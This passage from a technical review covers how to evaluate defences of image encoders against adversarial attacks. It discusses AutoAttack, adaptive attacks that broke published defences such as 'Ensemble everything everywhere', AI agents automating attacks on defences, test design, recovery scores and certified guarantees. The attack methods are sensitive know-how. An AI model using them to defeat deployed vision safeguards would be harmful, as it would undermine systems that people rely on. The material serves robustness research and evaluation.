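If the scores are 30, 10 and 5, with the right class first, the loss is −20/25 = −0.8. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the loss at −0.8, so rescaling the scores no longer hides a model's weakness to attack.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps against gradient masking. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.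 They present it as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one.

### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, developers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, and by 2020 nearly all did so, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this testing was enough. They attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one far below the claimed figure, often to that of an undefended model.

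The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Others had attacked a complicated system as a whole when one component provided most of its apparent strength.

Some had also chosen a loss that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could produce an image that didn't fool the model. Encoder-level attacks have this flaw when used to test a head, because distance from the clean embedding is only a proxy for damage to a task. A defence can therefore pass an encoder-level test because the attack maximised the wrong quantity.

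Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defence. AutoAttack's record since then supports them.

### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a three-part defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which needed no adversarial training. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the best on RobustBench, and 48% on the 100-class version, CIFAR-100.

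1. The network receives several copies of the image at once, each shrunk to a different resolution, enlarged again and altered with random noise.
2. Small classifiers read several of the network's layers, so each layer casts its own vote.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the votes in a way that limits the influence of any single layer.

Here is CrossMax on invented scores from three layers, where an attack has fooled only the last one.

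| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Average | 3.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −4 |

Averaging the scores would give "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's row, which turns layer 3 into −10, −11 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's column. Finally, it takes a middle value for each class, here the second highest, which gives "cat".

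When an attacker started from a blank image and changed it to push the model towards "cat", the result looked like a cat. This was also encouraging, because robust networks often behave this way and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code. Its score under AutoAttack was about the same as the one in the code's documentation. But when they plotted the loss around an image, they found many spikes, mostly caused by the random noise. They also ran a check that Zimmermann and colleagues devised for attacks, which replaces the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then counts how often the attack finds one. The original attack code found one only 60% of the time.

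For their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial images on that model, which is easier to attack, and then used the images on the original model. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255 as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
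| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of two attacks for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain PGD with enough steps was already a stronger attack than AutoAttack, and the largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. The defence still provides some robustness, since ordinary networks score zero at this budget. But with only 100 images, the true CIFAR-10 figure could be from about 6% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't test the versions that add adversarial training, because neither those models nor their training code was public.

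Fort found a bug in the first version of the re-examination that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original defence. Anyone who claims to have broken a defence should check their attacked images in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues write that all empirical defences of this kind have eventually been broken, except those based on adversarial training. That is a reason to demand more evidence for a new preprocessing step than for a new adversarially trained encoder.

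### Is evaluation getting harder?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, although the problem is easy to state and score. Work on language models has moved to goals such as preventing "harmful" output, where researchers disagree about what counts as success, nothing naturally limits what an attacker can do, and another language model often scores the results. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

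Attacks on images still have an exact pixel budget, and the attacker still has a gradient. But when the encoder feeds a language model, the answer is harder to score. A caption can be wrong in small ways, and the judge that decides whether it fits the picture also makes errors. Classification, segmentation, depth estimation and retrieval have fixed measures, so a cross-task test can rely on those and treat captioning scores with more caution.

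AI agents could make attacks take less work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for real defences and asked for adversarial images that break them. In March 2025, the best agent succeeded on 21%. In the later version, several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Those agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones can probably do more. Tramèr and colleagues said that adaptive attacks can't be automated, which was true of the tools of 2020 but may not stay true.

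Carlini and colleagues also found that researchers can check few defences. They selected 211 papers with public code but could run the code from only 46. The others failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

### A test for one defended encoder

A convincing test would start after the developer has published the encoder, defence and code and can no longer change them. It should cover dense tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation, semantic tasks such as classification and retrieval, and language tasks such as captioning and question answering. Someone other than the developer should choose at least two of the tasks and train the task heads for them on unfamiliar images. Otherwise the developer can tune the defence to the test, and results like FARE's collapse on satellite images stay hidden.

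#### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker uses | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-level | Encoder and defence | How far the embedding can move |
| Task-specific | Encoder, defence and one head | A small movement that this head can't tolerate |
| Joint | Encoder, defence and all heads | One image that breaks several tasks |
| Transfer | Models that the developer didn't train against | Masked gradients, or weaknesses shared with other encoders |

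The first three must include every part of the defence and average over any randomness. The attacker should know how the defence makes its random choices but not the choices it will make for a given image. Athalye and colleagues add that limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps is meaningless. Making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the defence more robust.

The attack code also needs testing. Zimmermann and colleagues' check is easy to adapt, because a tester can train a head on the defended encoder so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then see whether the attack finds them.

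A joint attack looks for one change that raises the losses of all the tasks:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_t \lambda_t\,L_t\big(g_t(f(T(x+\delta))),\,y_t\big)$$

The weights λ are necessary because the losses have different scales. If one task's gradient dominates, the attack breaks that task and leaves the others working, as happened when Liu and colleagues added the losses of a detector and CLIP. The tester should therefore try several sets of weights and attack the tasks in turn.

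#### Counting survivors

An image should count as robust on a task only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 0%.

The same reasoning applies across tasks. A robot that has to recognise an object, find its outline and judge its distance fails if any one of these goes wrong. If *s* is 1 when image *i* survives on task *t* and 0 otherwise, joint survival is

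$$J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\prod_t s_{i,t}$$

Suppose a defence holds on 80% of the images for each of four tasks. If failures are independent across tasks, it holds for all four on 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the images. If the same images fail on every task, the figure is 80%, and if no image fails on more than one task, it is 20%. Separate scores for each task therefore don't show how often the defence protects all four. Since the tasks share an encoder, their failures probably overlap, but measuring the overlap requires counting the images on which the defence holds for every task.

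Few datasets have labels for every task, so the tester may have to compare the system's answer for each attacked image with its answer for the clean version. Depth maps and captions aren't simply right or wrong, so the tester needs to set a threshold for acceptable answers in advance, such as a depth error of no more than 1.25 times the error on the clean image.

#### More than one budget

A defence that is more robust than another at a perturbation budget of 4/255 can be less robust at 8/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image, which gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Moving away from RobustBench's usual budget changed the rank of nearly every defence. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places, and 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by five or more when the Euclidean (L2) size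 of the change was limited.

They also built sets of attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they had held back for testing, including up to 10 under the per-pixel limit. AutoAttack therefore isn't always the strongest standard test, even for classifiers with no unusual defence.

The test should include adversarial patches at several sizes and positions, as well as small changes to every pixel. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack.

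#### Reporting the worst task

An average over tasks has the same fault as an average over attacks, because the attacker can choose the weakest task. To compare tasks with different measures, we can ask how much of the damage a defence repairs:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{defended, attacked}-\text{undefended, attacked}}{\text{undefended, clean}-\text{undefended, attacked}}$$

A recovery of 0% means the defence achieves nothing, and 100% means the attacked system works as well as the original did on clean images. A defence that harms clean performance can't reach 100%. In Kowalczuk and colleagues' depth test, the error under the task-specific attack was 1.79 without DeACL and 1.71 with it, compared with 0.61 on clean images. The recovery is therefore (1.71 − 1.79) / (0.61 − 1.79), or 7%.

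Engineers need the clean score for each task as well as the recovery, because most images that a system processes are not attacked, and the clean score shows how much the defence lowers performance on those.

### A guarantee for every linear head

A proof could cover heads that don't exist yet, which no set of attacks can do. If the encoder's developer can prove a limit on how far an attack can move the embedding, anyone with a linear head can use Nern and colleagues' condition on the head's lead and weights to check whether it is safe.

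Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, turn this into a procedure for an encoder that runs as a cloud service.

1. The customer sends an image and receives its embedding.
2. The customer works out how much movement their own head can tolerate for this image.
3. The customer sends that number back with the image.
4. The service returns a radius for the pixels. No change smaller than this radius can move the embedding by more than the tolerated amount.

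The service finds the radius by binary search, checking each candidate against an upper bound on how far the embedding can move. The customer makes two requests per image, compared with about 10,000 for randomised smoothing of the whole system, and doesn't have to reveal the head.

The guarantees depend on how the developer trained the encoder. Qu and colleagues penalised large weight matrices during training, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change. With randomised smoothing on the head, their encoder gave a house-number classifier an average guaranteed radius of 0.275, compared with 0.011 for an ordinary encoder and 0.014 for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training can therefore make an encoder harder to attack while its robustness remains hard to prove.

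Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, bring this approach to CLIP and SigLIP 2. They average the embeddings of many noisy copies of the image. Let *S* be ½(1 + *c*), where *c* is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean image. For noise of standard deviation σ and a change of straight-line size *r*, the cosine similarity between the attacked average and the clean embedding is at least

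$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. If *c* = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, the guarantee is 0.57. Without any attack it is 0.8, because the noise alone moves the embedding that far. The head in the earlier example, with a lead of 2 and weights of size 10, needs 0.98, so this bound could never protect it.

A task head can tolerate more change in the embedding when the right answer leads the alternatives by a wider margin. Suppose an image's similarity to the right class is 0.9 and its similarity to an unrelated class is 0.1. Xia and colleagues' formula then requires a cosine similarity of about 0.82 between the clean and attacked embeddings. If the choice is instead between two captions whose similarity to each other is 0.8, and the right one leads by only 0.02, the formula requires more than 0.999. On COCO, SigLIP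 2 ranked a right caption first for 67.7% of clean images, but the best guarantee at a radius of 0.5 covered only 16.0%.

That radius is also very small, since an attack at 8/255 can be 24 times as large. Xia and colleagues added a trained denoiser and a small network that refines the embedding. With both, the cosine similarity for the embedding itself must stay above 0.5 within an average radius of 0.46 for CLIP and 0.51 for SigLIP 2.

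Guarantees for language tasks are less developed. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that certification best suits individual components such as the encoder and remains difficult for the whole system. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts a model's outputs into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, and certifies the class instead of the wording. It notes that standard certificates require tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input.

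Xia and colleagues' empirical results look much stronger than their guarantees, but they show one of the five symptoms. As the budget grew from 0.5 to 16, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy under attack fell only from 86.8% to 86.2%. Over the same range, the attack pushed the cosine similarity of nearly all embeddings below 0.5. The attack optimised only that similarity and did not target the classification head. The 86% figure can't be treated as robust accuracy until the test is repeated with an attack on the head's prediction.

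### When is it enough to stop transfer attacks?

PubDef, a 2024 defence for classifiers, trains a model on attacks computed on public models and is meant to protect only against attackers who rely on such models. This goal is easier than white-box robustness, so the model can keep more of its performance on clean inputs.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing defence should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the system. They would find a claim to defend against transfer attacks alone too narrow, because it does not cover query attacks.

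Evidence from transfer attacks can still be enough in practice if three conditions hold. The deployed weights must be private and differ substantially from any public version. The operator must be able to limit or notice repeated queries. An occasional successful attack must do little harm, as with a filter that sorts holiday photographs. A robot that uses a frozen public DINOv2 fails the first condition. Even where all three hold, the tester should use surrogates that were not used to train the defence, and strong transfer methods such as SIA instead of plain PGD.

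The evidence needed also depends on the purpose of the claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes protecting a system from a real adversary from using robustness to measure progress in machine learning. Blocking the easiest attacks helps protect a system but provides little evidence of whether encoders have become less fragile.

### How the main defences score

The table applies the recovery formula to published results and gives each defence's weakest task. It leaves out the robot defences, whose tasks are all forms of manipulation. The diffusion results come from both Belousov and colleagues and the PaliGemma tests in *Dithering Defense*.

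The rows aren't a ranking because their budgets and attacks differ. The three highest figures come from tests in which the attacker ignored the language model, part of the defence, or both. Only dithering and diffusion have results for both dense and language tasks, and none of these results includes a joint attack or a count of the inputs that survived on both kinds of task.

| Defence and budget | Tasks attacked | What the attacker used | Recovery on the weakest task |
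|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL on DINO, 8/255 | Classification, segmentation, depth | Encoder and head | −8% (street-scene segmentation) |
| FARE in LLaVA, 8/255 | Captioning, question answering | Whole multimodal model | 12% (captioning) |
| Strong diffusion, 3/255 | Classification, segmentation, depth, retrieval, captioning, question answering | Denoiser and encoder on DINOv2; encoder alone on PaliGemma | 26% (counting questions) |
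| AdvXL ViT-L in LLaVA, 8/255 | Captioning, question answering | Whole multimodal model | 41% (captioning) |
| Robustness tokens on DINOv2-G, 8/255 | Classification, segmentation | Encoder and head, but not the tokens | 44% (segmentation) |
| Dithering and blur, 3/255 | Classification, segmentation, depth, retrieval, captioning, question answering | Encoder, head and rounding on DINOv2, but not the blur; encoder alone on PaliGemma | 49% (counting questions) |
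| Feature-space smoothing in LLaVA, 16/255 | Classification, captioning, question answering | Encoder and added modules, but not the language model | 62% (question answering) |
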